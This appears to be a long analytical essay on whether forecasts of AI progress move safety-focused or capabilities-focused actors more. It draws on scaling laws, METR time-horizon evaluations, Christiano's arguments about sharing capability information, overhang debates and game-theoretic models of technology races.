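# Do safety-focused and capabilities-focused actors respond differently to AI progress forecasts?

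## What counts as a response to an AI forecast?

An AI progress forecast is a public statement of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when. Some give a year for human-level AI, some extend a trend line, and some are month-by-month stories of the coming years. Companies, academics and independent researchers publish them, and investors, governments and people who work on AI safety read them. AI safety is the effort to reduce AI's risks, from misuse by criminals to the loss of human control over very capable systems.

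A forecast that powerful AI is close gives safety researchers a reason to hurry and investors a reason to pay for more chips. Information that helps both people who reduce a risk and people who increase it is called dual-use, and people who forecast AI progress have long worried that their work fits this description. Whether publishing a forecast does good or harm depends partly on who changes their plans in response, and by how much.

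### Forecasts, evaluations and scaling results

Much of what people call a forecast is a measurement. Cotra (2026) makes an actual forecast in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She started from evidence that progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, had been about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the continuing speed. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, within a year, which nobody can check yet. A person's estimate of when AI will reach such a level is their "timeline".

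A capability evaluation tests what an existing AI system can do. The best known comes from METR, a research non-profit, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve giving the system's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. In the simplest version, the log odds of success equal a − b·log₂(t), where t is the human time, a is higher for more capable systems, and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, so the horizon is the t at which the expression equals zero.

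*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's estimate for its successor, GPT-5, is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. These figures describe the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

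An evaluation becomes a forecast when somebody draws a line through successive results and extends it. METR's chart of time horizons became a forecast this way, and it is a good example of dual-use information. Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians, write that the chart presumably convinced many people of AI's future investment returns, and that it helped spur campaigning for a slowdown, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They make both points in passing and don't measure either effect.

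A scaling result is a published finding that more computing power or data did, or did not, improve models as predicted. The classic one is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reports that language models' error fell smoothly as the models, their training datasets and the computing power grew. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

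### What a scaling law predicts

This error is the model's "loss", which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" being next. The loss is the average, over every token in a long text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

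A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as computing power, data or model size grows. The textbook chapter on the subject in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

Here C is the quantity that grows, such as the computing power used for training. L∞ is the floor below which loss will not fall, however large C becomes. A and α are positive constants, and α determines how quickly loss approaches the floor as C grows. Because this is a power law, each doubling of C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion.

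The formula is useful because a developer can train a series of cheap small models, fit the constants to their losses, and estimate the loss from a run a hundred times larger before paying for it. Such advance estimates are unusual for research spending. Kaplan and colleagues, whose version of the formula has no floor, put α at about 0.05 for well-allocated computing power. At that value, a hundredfold increase in computing power reduces the loss to about 79% of its original level, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much computing power.

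The prediction covers only loss. It does not show whether the larger model will be able to find security holes or run a laboratory, though Raschka finds it striking how well loss still tracks the performance that users perceive. The constants are not universal either. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) cautions that the law's form and coefficients may depend on the model's architecture and the range of sizes, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves expected the trend to flatten eventually.

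*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same body of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Because the chart plots loss against release date rather than computing power, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more computing power.

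### The two sides, and the companies in between

An actor, whether a person or an organisation, is capabilities-focused if its next unit of money or labour would go mainly to making AI more capable, and safety-focused if it would go mainly to reducing risks from AI. This definition ignores stated aims and average spending because the effect of a forecast depends on the money or labour it might move. For example, a company with a large and excellent safety team is still capabilities-focused if it would spend an extra billion dollars mostly on chips to train a stronger model.

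Mixed actors, most obviously the leading AI companies, do both safety and capabilities work. Their budgets rarely separate the two, and some work serves both ends. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A single decision can also fit either motive. When METR investigated how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from speeding up rival developers. A company might do so because it worries about a dangerous race or because it wants to protect its lead.

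OpenAI made the opposite choice and published its loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), conceded that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but argued that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. One decision by such a company can be classified by where the money or staff then went, which is usually easier than classifying the company as a whole.

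### Belief, intention and allocation

Safety-focused and capabilities-focused actors can differ at any of three stages: whether they believe a forecast, whether they plan to act on it, and whether they then do so.

A change in belief is the easiest response to observe, since people announce it. A week after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI researcher Tom Davidson wrote *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), which described a strong shift towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon. He shifted only moderately towards expecting this automation to compound until it produced superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still get in the way. Neither shift shows whether any budget changed.

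Intention covers plans, pledges and views on policy. Some AI companies publish capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which they say they will take stronger precautions. According to Cotra, one of Anthropic's thresholds applies when the company observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Such a threshold ties a future decision to a measurement, but it counts only as an intention until the company acts on it.

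Allocation means moving money, computing power, staff or dates. In the strict sense, an actor responds to a forecast only if the forecast causes a change in allocation. A safety researcher may believe a forecast immediately but have no funds to move, while an investor who doubts the forecast date may buy shares because other investors believe it.

### Three meanings of "more responsive"

A response is symmetric if both sides change their effort by a similar proportion after the same information, and asymmetric if one side changes its effort proportionally more. Proportions are the natural way to compare a small field with a huge industry. They can also mislead badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a forecast causes these changes and no others:

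| | Before | Increase | Money added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $200 million | 50% | $100 million |
| Capabilities spending | $400 billion | 1% | $4 billion |

Safety spending responds 50 times more strongly than capabilities spending in percentage terms, but capabilities gains 40 times more money. Both statements are true, and someone who wanted to defend or attack the publication of forecasts could cite either. The two measures conflict because capabilities spending starts out 2,000 times larger, so safety spending would have to grow by 2,000% to match the dollar value of a 1% rise in capabilities spending.

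The third meaning is the effect on risk, which matters most for deciding whether to publish and which neither comparison settles. In the example, publication lowers risk only if the extra $100 million of safety spending removes more risk than the extra $4 billion of capabilities spending adds. An extra safety dollar must therefore remove more than 40 times the risk that an extra capabilities dollar adds. If the true ratio is 100, the forecast lowered risk, but if it is 10, the forecast raised it, even though safety spending rose by 50%.

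No one has measured this ratio, and it need not stay constant. An extra $100 million for safety may achieve little if there are too few trained people to hire. A dollar spent on capabilities may add less risk than it appears to if it only brings forward progress that was coming anyway. Low investment can leave an overhang, which is room for rapid progress when investment later rises. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was making a claim about this third meaning when he argued that sharing information about AI capabilities reduces risk on balance, even if it raises investment. Percentages alone cannot confirm or refute that claim.

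### Why cause is hard to establish

If AI companies announce bigger data centres in the month after a striking forecast, the forecast may not be the cause. Real progress affects both forecasts and spending, because better models lead forecasters to bring their dates forward and also attract customers and capital. The drop in OpenAI's loss after February 2026 could have produced more alarming forecasts and larger budgets even if no investor had read a forecast.

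Investment plans also influence forecasts. Cotra treats the computing power used in training as one of the factors that determine AI capabilities, alongside better algorithms, so a forecaster who expects spending on computing to rise will predict faster progress.

Private information creates a less obvious bias. OpenAI published its loss figures on November 22, 2026, about nine months after the acceleration in them began, but its staff could see each result as it came in. If the company changed its plans in the spring, an observer who compares its spending before and after November will find no response, while a safety funder who first saw the figures in November and acted on them will appear highly responsive. Both may have reacted equally strongly to the same facts. Since capabilities-focused companies generally have the private results and most safety-focused bodies do not, studies that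 measure responses from the publication date will tend to overstate the difference between the two groups.

When people cite a forecast as the reason for a decision, it shows that the forecast was useful in an argument, but it is weak evidence that the forecast changed the decision. A chief executive who has already decided to build a data centre can cite a steep trend line to shareholders, and a charity can cite the same trend line to donors to justify a programme it planned last year.

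### What better evidence looks like

The easiest way to improve the evidence is to find dated decisions. A budget or hiring plan from before a forecast, a revised one from after it, and minutes recording the reason for the change are much stronger evidence than a speech. The evidence is stronger still if the organisation had earlier ruled out the direction the plan took, because a prior decision then cannot explain the change.

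Surprise announcements offer another way to identify responses. If a result is announced at a time no outsider expected, and little else happens that day, a sudden change in behaviour is probably partly a response to the news. Event studies of financial markets rely on this idea. It works best for share prices, which move in minutes, and much less well for research programmes and power stations, which take years to change.

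The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that give information to a random group of people and withhold it from others. Economists turned to these experiments because they faced the same difficulty in separating cause from effect. Expectations and decisions "are jointly determined", as a group of them wrote on the economics site VoxEU. From 2012, the Bank of Italy included information about recent inflation in its quarterly survey for a randomly chosen group of firms, but not for others. In *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele (2020) found that the information affected how firms allocated resources. Firms that it led to expect higher inflation raised their prices, sought more credit, and cut employment and capital. When interest rates were already as low as the central bank could set them, the firms raised prices more and no longer cut jobs.

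A comparable experiment on AI forecasts measured only beliefs and intentions. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group saw no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because respondents found it more credible. Support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income barely changed in any group. A nearer date may therefore not produce a stronger reaction, though the survey covered members of the public, who control no AI budgets.

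Surveys have their own weaknesses, including experimenter demand effects, in which people give the answer they think the researcher wants (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023, *Designing Information Provision Experiments*). An ideal study would show different forecasts to randomly chosen grant-makers, engineers and investors, then follow their money and careers for a year or more. Even that design would fail for the largest AI developers, because there are only a handful of them, they read one another's announcements, and no researcher can keep a public forecast from half of them.

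## Why might a forecast move one side more than the other?

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) gives one of the few detailed arguments that people learning what AI can do helps precautions more than it helps AI development. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, which was deciding how much to publish about its tests of language model agents (models set up to carry out tasks in many steps). Christiano wanted the team to share its tasks, results and descriptions of what the agents did well and badly. He was writing about capability evaluations rather than predicted dates, but most of his reasons also apply to forecasts, which outsiders often base on such evaluations.

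He relied on four main claims: the people who build AI already know what it can do, the people most eager to scale it up already face diminishing returns, policy depends more on consensus and clarity than investment does, and early investment slows later progress. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing would be 5 to 10 times larger than the harms of acceleration. He had no data for this estimate and based it partly on his impression that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. He warned that the post was not a complete or convincing argument.

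### What builders already know

People who work with language models every day have a sense of what the models can do that ministers, regulators and most academics lack. Outsiders therefore learn more from a published measurement than developers do. If outsiders are also the people most likely to demand precautions, publication should lead to more caution than acceleration. One reader of the post added that secrecy can backfire, because developers keep talking among themselves while safety researchers are taken by surprise.

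But outsiders include investors. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in *2026: This is AGI*, described agents that can work for long stretches as functionally equivalent to artificial general intelligence, and told company founders, "Your dreams for 2030 just became possible for 2026." Builders are also outsiders to one another's companies. When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, it assumed that its rivals could learn from it.

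Even inside a company, the evidence can be hard to interpret. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Close observers can also be badly wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), a METR forecaster wrote that the software engineering predictions she had made on January 14 for the whole of 2026 already looked much too conservative a month later.

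Christiano's claim therefore now holds fairly well for a company's knowledge of its own models, but much less well for its knowledge of rivals. If a developer changed its budget because an outside group published results about the developer's own model, and its staff had already seen those results, that would count against the claim even for a company's own models.

### Diminishing returns to enthusiasm

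Christiano thought in 2023 that the people most excited about scaling were already pushing hard enough to run short of computing power, investment and trained scientists. Under those conditions, each new enthusiast speeds up progress by less than the one before. But he expected policy to respond strongly to the same news because it had more room to change.

Supply did turn out to be a constraint. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in its *Data Insights* that the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins chips and memory into one unit. But investors in 2023 were nowhere near the most they could spend. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure that year and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

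The research itself has not obviously slowed down either. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) AI that does research also eases the shortage of trained scientists, which is one of the shortages Christiano listed.

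None of this refutes the claim outright. Even if ten times the money bought only three times the progress, a boom would look much the same from outside. The claim would fail if an extra dollar still bought as much progress as it used to, after subtracting the gains from better algorithms and from AI's own research. Nobody has managed to separate these contributions. But the suggestion that the enthusiasts of 2023 had little room left to expand looks wrong in hindsight.

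### Consensus, clarity and policy

Christiano expected information about dangerous capabilities to be a very important influence on company policy and law, unless an AI system caused a visible disaster first. Clearer evidence leaves fewer respectable arguments for a reckless decision. A company decides how heavily to guard a model against theft partly by estimating how much harm a thief could do with it, so a company that underestimates that harm will guard the model too lightly.

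However, clarity about AI progress can also make actors less cautious. A government that becomes convinced of AI's power may decide to develop it before its rivals do, and in some formal models of technology races, competitors take less care once they know one another's position. Knowing that a dangerous ability has arrived also doesn't give anyone a workable plan for dealing with it.

A reader worried that companies might compete for the best score on a test of dangerous capabilities to show off their models. He suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models. The evaluation team replied that it had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also made it harder to compare models.

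Christiano's claim would be doubtful if clear and widely accepted evidence of danger emerged and subsidies for AI grew, but rules and company precautions stayed the same. Governments and companies have had several years to make decisions that could test the claim, but the evidence is spread across those separate decisions, and no single measurement can settle it.

### The overhang

Suppose a forecast persuades AI developers to raise their spending tenfold in 2024, when they would otherwise have done so in 2026. By 2026, they are spending the same amount as they would have without the forecast. If spending were all that mattered, the forecast would have sped up progress only during those two years. This is the simplest form of the overhang argument. Christiano used chips as his example. If AI companies buy all the available chips today, they can train bigger models next year, but their next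 increase must wait until factories make more chips, and the one after that must wait for new factories.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes a related view among the opinions its author had heard against slowing AI, which is that faster work now makes later progress smoother.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, drafted in August 2023, gives the best reply. The post, which is about pausing large training runs, argues that progress needs hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including enough skilled people working in one place, and that demand from AI companies helps produce all of these. A pause would lead chipmakers to invest less and fewer people to enter the field, so progress would not quickly return to its old path afterwards. The same reasoning applies in reverse to an early investment boom, which builds factories and trains engineers and so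 makes later progress faster. The post adds that anyone who expects an indirect effect to outweigh the direct one should have to show that it does.

A commenter beneath the post estimated how much larger the first training run after a three-year pause could be. Three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would multiply the computing power a given sum can buy by 64. Better algorithms might contribute another factor of 64, and a willingness to spend that doubled every year would contribute a factor of 8, so the run could be about 32,000 times larger. The author answered that chipmakers would not keep up this pace if their largest customers stopped buying. The commenter thought video games and the use of existing models would sustain demand. They disagreed about how much of the hardware industry depends on the most advanced AI training.

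The overhang argument requires progress to depend on something that money cannot speed up in the same way, such as building a chip factory. If capability instead follows a pure exponential, K(t) = K₀e^(gt), and a burst of investment shifts the whole curve one day earlier, AI reaches every later milestone exactly one day early and none of the lost time is regained.

Epoch AI's figures on computing capacity offer a partial test of Christiano's argument. The capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. If Christiano is right, growth should slow after a surge, but it would also be expected to slow in any industry growing from a much larger base. AI capabilities, meanwhile, have improved faster. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to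 Mowshowitz. Progress might have been even faster without the 2023 boom, but the later slowdown has not yet appeared in capabilities, where it would matter most. Comparing fields of AI would give better evidence against the argument. If fields that received heavy investment early went on to progress at least as fast as similar fields that received it late, that would largely refute the claim of an overhang.

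### A day now against a day later

Christiano put rough numbers on the trade. Suppose that extra investment speeds AI up by one day now, and that slower progress later gives back c days. If each later day is worth v of today's days for reducing risk, the net value, measured in today's days, is

cv − 1

Christiano guessed that c was 0.5 for investment in language model agents but was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He thought v was probably about 2, and in many cases much more. For policy work, he expected the value of a day to double several times, so 4 is a reasonable higher estimate of v.

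| Days given back (c) | Net value if v = 1 | Net value if v = 2 | Net value if v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

His central guesses give zero, which fits his stated ambivalence about speeding up agents. With v at 2, his range for c gives anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. Whether the result is a gain or a loss depends on whether c is larger than 1/v, and nobody has measured either number.

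A footnote to the post makes the result less reassuring today. Christiano wrote that c must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding everything up by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. It is above average in neglected areas, as agents were in 2023, and below average in areas with heavy investment. He put c well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware, so speeding them up also speeds up later progress. If c were −0.5 and v were 2, a one-day acceleration would lose the equivalent of two of today's days. The effect of a forecast therefore depends on what the investment that follows it pays for. Buying up existing chips may slow later progress, while building more chip factories probably speeds it up.

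As for v, Christiano expected safety researchers to do better work once they could study failures in systems close to the dangerous ones. Their work has moved in that direction. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, and the paper links the change to the spread of chat models. Some of the yearly shares are based on fewer than 50 papers, and a change of subject does not prove that a day of research now removes more risk. If researchers learned little more from much stronger models than they could have learned from weaker ones, v would be close to 1 and the trade would look poor.

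One reader noted that the calculation assumes the next jump in capability will not be catastrophic, since days saved for later are worthless if nobody is alive to use them. Another agreed that sharing test results was good on balance but disputed the post's separate argument that agents are an unusually safe kind of AI because they work in steps people can follow. He expected companies to train agents end to end by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the whole task and makes the steps harder to check. Developers have since relied heavily on such training. This weakens Christiano's argument that agents are unusually safe, but it doesn't affect his argument for publishing what they can do.

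### Money moves faster than people

The simplest argument for a larger capabilities response is that capabilities companies can act faster. A company with cash or credit can order chips within weeks of changing its mind, while a small research field like AI safety needs years to find people, train them and find others to supervise them. If both sides believe a forecast on the same day, the capabilities side will respond first because it mostly needs capital, and with a short timeline it may be the only one that responds in time.

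Recent growth rates give this some support. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, capital spending by the largest cloud computing companies has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out and approached half a trillion dollars in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time staff working on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year.

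Within that total, the number of technical safety researchers only doubled, from 300 to 600, or about 26% a year. Non-technical staff, including those working on policy, grew from 100 to 500, or about 71% a year, almost the same rate as the cloud companies' spending. This difference is consistent with the shortage of trained people mainly holding back technical research, and with Christiano's view that policy has more room to respond. The comparison is between rough headcount estimates and dollars, and neither series shows that a forecast caused the growth.

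Capital can also be slow to take effect. In 2025, extra spending could not buy more high-bandwidth memory than factories were able to make. Lending is limited too, although Epoch AI judges in *AI data centers* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Safety groups can also spend on computing power, and can give some of their research to AI agents instead of waiting for graduates. If safety groups put new money to work within months of a forecast while developers' larger budgets waited for chips and electricity, safety groups would respond faster than developers, contrary to the argument from speed.

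### Profit and predictable returns

A forecast that powerful AI will arrive sooner raises the profit investors can hope to make, and they keep that profit. Someone who pays to reduce the risk of a catastrophe shares the benefit with everybody, including rivals who paid nothing. This makes risk reduction a public good, which markets usually supply too little of. The forecast therefore gives investors a more direct reason to act than it gives safety funders, who can hope that somebody else will act.

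Forecasts of faster AI progress may move capabilities spending more than safety spending, because investors can profit from acting on them while safety work relies more on donations and public grants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists up to £4 million in seed grants from the UK's AI Security Institute for safeguarding society against AI, and $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. These figures are levels of spending, so they don't show how spending changes in response to a forecast. The profit motive can also make investors slower to react, if share prices already reflect the forecast or if faster progress would soon make today's chips obsolete. And some safety work pays for itself, because customers avoid a product that leaks their data. The argument would look weak if surprising forecasts regularly moved donations and public grants but not private investment.

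Predictability strengthens the profit motive. The 2022 Anthropic paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues) argued that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. A company that can estimate a model's loss in advance can compare the cost of training with the revenue the model might bring in, which makes the spending easier to justify inside a large institution. The paper notes that about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, organisations in several countries began to disclose models of similar size. It doesn't separate the effect of the scaling laws from the effect of seeing GPT-3 work.

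The same paper suggests why safety-focused actors may get less use out of such a forecast. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the model with 13 billion and 80% for the one with 175 billion. An investor with thousands of possible customers can rely on the average, but someone trying to prevent a single dangerous ability needs to know when it will appear, which the scaling law does not show.

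A predictable trend can also discourage spending. In one of the paper's experiments, Ganguli and colleagues tested language models as film recommendation systems and saw steady improvement with size. Extending the trend, they found that a model would need about 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised system, so for several years nobody would have a commercial reason to build one. Scaling laws reduce uncertainty, but whether that raises investment depends on what the curve predicts. If developers put just as much money into research that had no fitted trend, predictability would explain little of their investment.

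### When safety research improves the product

A forecast that prompts more safety research but no new investment might still advance capabilities, because some safety work also improves the product. For example, an insight into how a model works may reveal how to build a better one. Nate Soares, posting as So8res, warned that interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, could accidentally produce serious capability gains before it delivers safety. He still praised the research, but thought researchers might have to start keeping their findings private.

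Defenders of open safety research answer that useful ideas for improving AI are hard to find by accident, and that developers ignore most published ones until somebody shows that they work at scale. Some have guessed that the harm from faster progress is only 1% to 10% of the research's value for safety. As researchers move towards studying deployed chat models, their findings become more relevant to the risks of real products, but also easier for the companies that own them to use. A record of which published safety methods companies adopted, and how their models' performance changed afterwards, would help settle the matter. If companies rarely adopted these methods, or if doing so made their models no more capable, the worry that safety research speeds up AI progress would largely disappear.

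### Why the responses might be equal

Both sides may be responding to the same evidence. If powerful AI is five years away instead of twenty, the possible profits and harms are both closer, and everyone has more at stake. Staff and money also move between the two sides, so a forecast that affects one tends to affect the other. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, were working at Anthropic two years later and co-wrote the paper on predictability and surprise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a pledge of $25 billion by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a forecast that raises the company's value also increases what the foundation can give away.

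Even with a link of this kind, the two sides may move by different amounts. Companies can usually outbid charities for researchers, so researchers may move mostly from charities to companies, and a pledge counts as a response only once somebody spends the money. An equal percentage response would also widen the dollar gap between the two sides. If the invented budgets of $200 million and $400 billion both grew by 10%, safety would gain $20 million and capabilities $40 billion.

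If the ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending moved in the same direction after several separate surprises, that would be a reason to reject the symmetric view. A steady ratio would be weaker evidence for the symmetric view, because a fast response from investors could cancel out a strong but slower one from safety funders.

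## What do models of technology races predict when capabilities become known?

A developer that learns how strong its rivals are may become more careful or less careful. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can help predict which. Each model's prediction is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. The models give different answers about whether openness about capabilities makes a race more dangerous, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about luck and about who decides what to reveal.

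### When the strongest team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

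A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing to another team as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, all n teams choose the same level of safety. Suppose one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and a win is worth s × e more than a loss. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now ε higher. The gain and the cost balance at

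s = µ / (en)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1.

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams take more care because they will probably win anyway. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

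| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

At maximum enmity, public information is the most dangerous in both examples. Only weak teams take large risks when information is private, so a dangerous win requires every team to be weak. When information is public, two strong teams with similar capabilities are enough for a dangerous win.

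The last row is an exception that applies to races where enmity is low and capability matters little, as Armstrong and colleagues also noted. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles safety for a leader who can see that its lead is small, but increases safety by only a third for a leader who can't see its lead.

The column with no information mostly no longer applies to AI companies. Armstrong and colleagues compared it to the AI research of their time, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that can estimate its next model's loss from a scaling law knows much more about its own position. Publishing measurements today therefore resembles a move from private to public information. The danger the model predicts from that move depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees winning the race, which is rarely true in research.

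### When luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that certainty with odds. Two states compete for a powerful military technology, and each again chooses how much safety to give up for performance. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

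The number m measures the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a lead produces victory. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever the lead. A side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

When performance largely determines who wins a race, a state that knows it is level with its rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, because a small gain in performance will probably decide the winner. When luck plays a larger part, cutting the same corners improves a state's chance of winning much less, and both states become more careful. If capabilities are private, a state that knows only that it is weak may take risks to catch up with a rival whose capabilities it can't see. Public information would show some of these states that they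 are too far behind for the risk to be worth taking.

In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, private information is the most dangerous case when m is below 6, and public information is the most dangerous when m is above 6. No information is always at least as safe as private information.

The paper illustrates these forces with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own and found out in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information might have prevented the build-up. But ignorance of Soviet numbers cannot explain why the United States kept building after it learned the truth, reaching more than 1,000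 missiles by 1965. Their example of a close race in public view is the launch of Sputnik. The United States responded by reviving its delayed satellite programme and reached orbit four months after Sputnik. The case shows that a state sped up, but it is little evidence of whether that state took fewer precautions.

Forecasts can also affect how decisive states believe the race to be, a role they did not have in the earlier model. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect fast, certain progress probably also believe the race is decisive, and warn that unfounded hype could therefore add to the risk. A scaling law might have this effect by making progress more predictable, without revealing anything about a particular rival. A forecast that the winner will gain an overwhelming advantage could also raise enmity, which in the model includes how much a state stands to lose if its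 rival wins.

The danger grows further if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. With no information, enmity at 0.9 and both states contributing equally to overall safety, the formula gives a level of safety 45% lower than if only the winner's precautions counted. This figure doesn't hold if the race was already safe enough for the upper limit on safety to apply.

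In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that top AI labs regularly published capability results while investing significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. They thought uncertainty about technical progress could explain this, but cautioned against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own. Nobody has measured m for AI, so nobody can use the model to tell which side of the switch the current race is on.

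### When a developer chooses whether to warn

Both models fix in advance what everyone knows. In practice, a company decides whether to publish what it has found, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models that decision. Its motivating case is Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. As evidence that companies react to news of progress elsewhere, Ding cites OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which the company started within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough.

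The model has two laboratories. Laboratory A privately knows whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and what it would lose by issuing a warning. If it has the evidence, it can warn the public or stay silent. A warning proves the danger and prompts defenders to act, for example by patching software, but does not directly show how advanced A's research is. Laboratory B sees only whether A issued a warning, then chooses whether to keep its planned pace or speed up.

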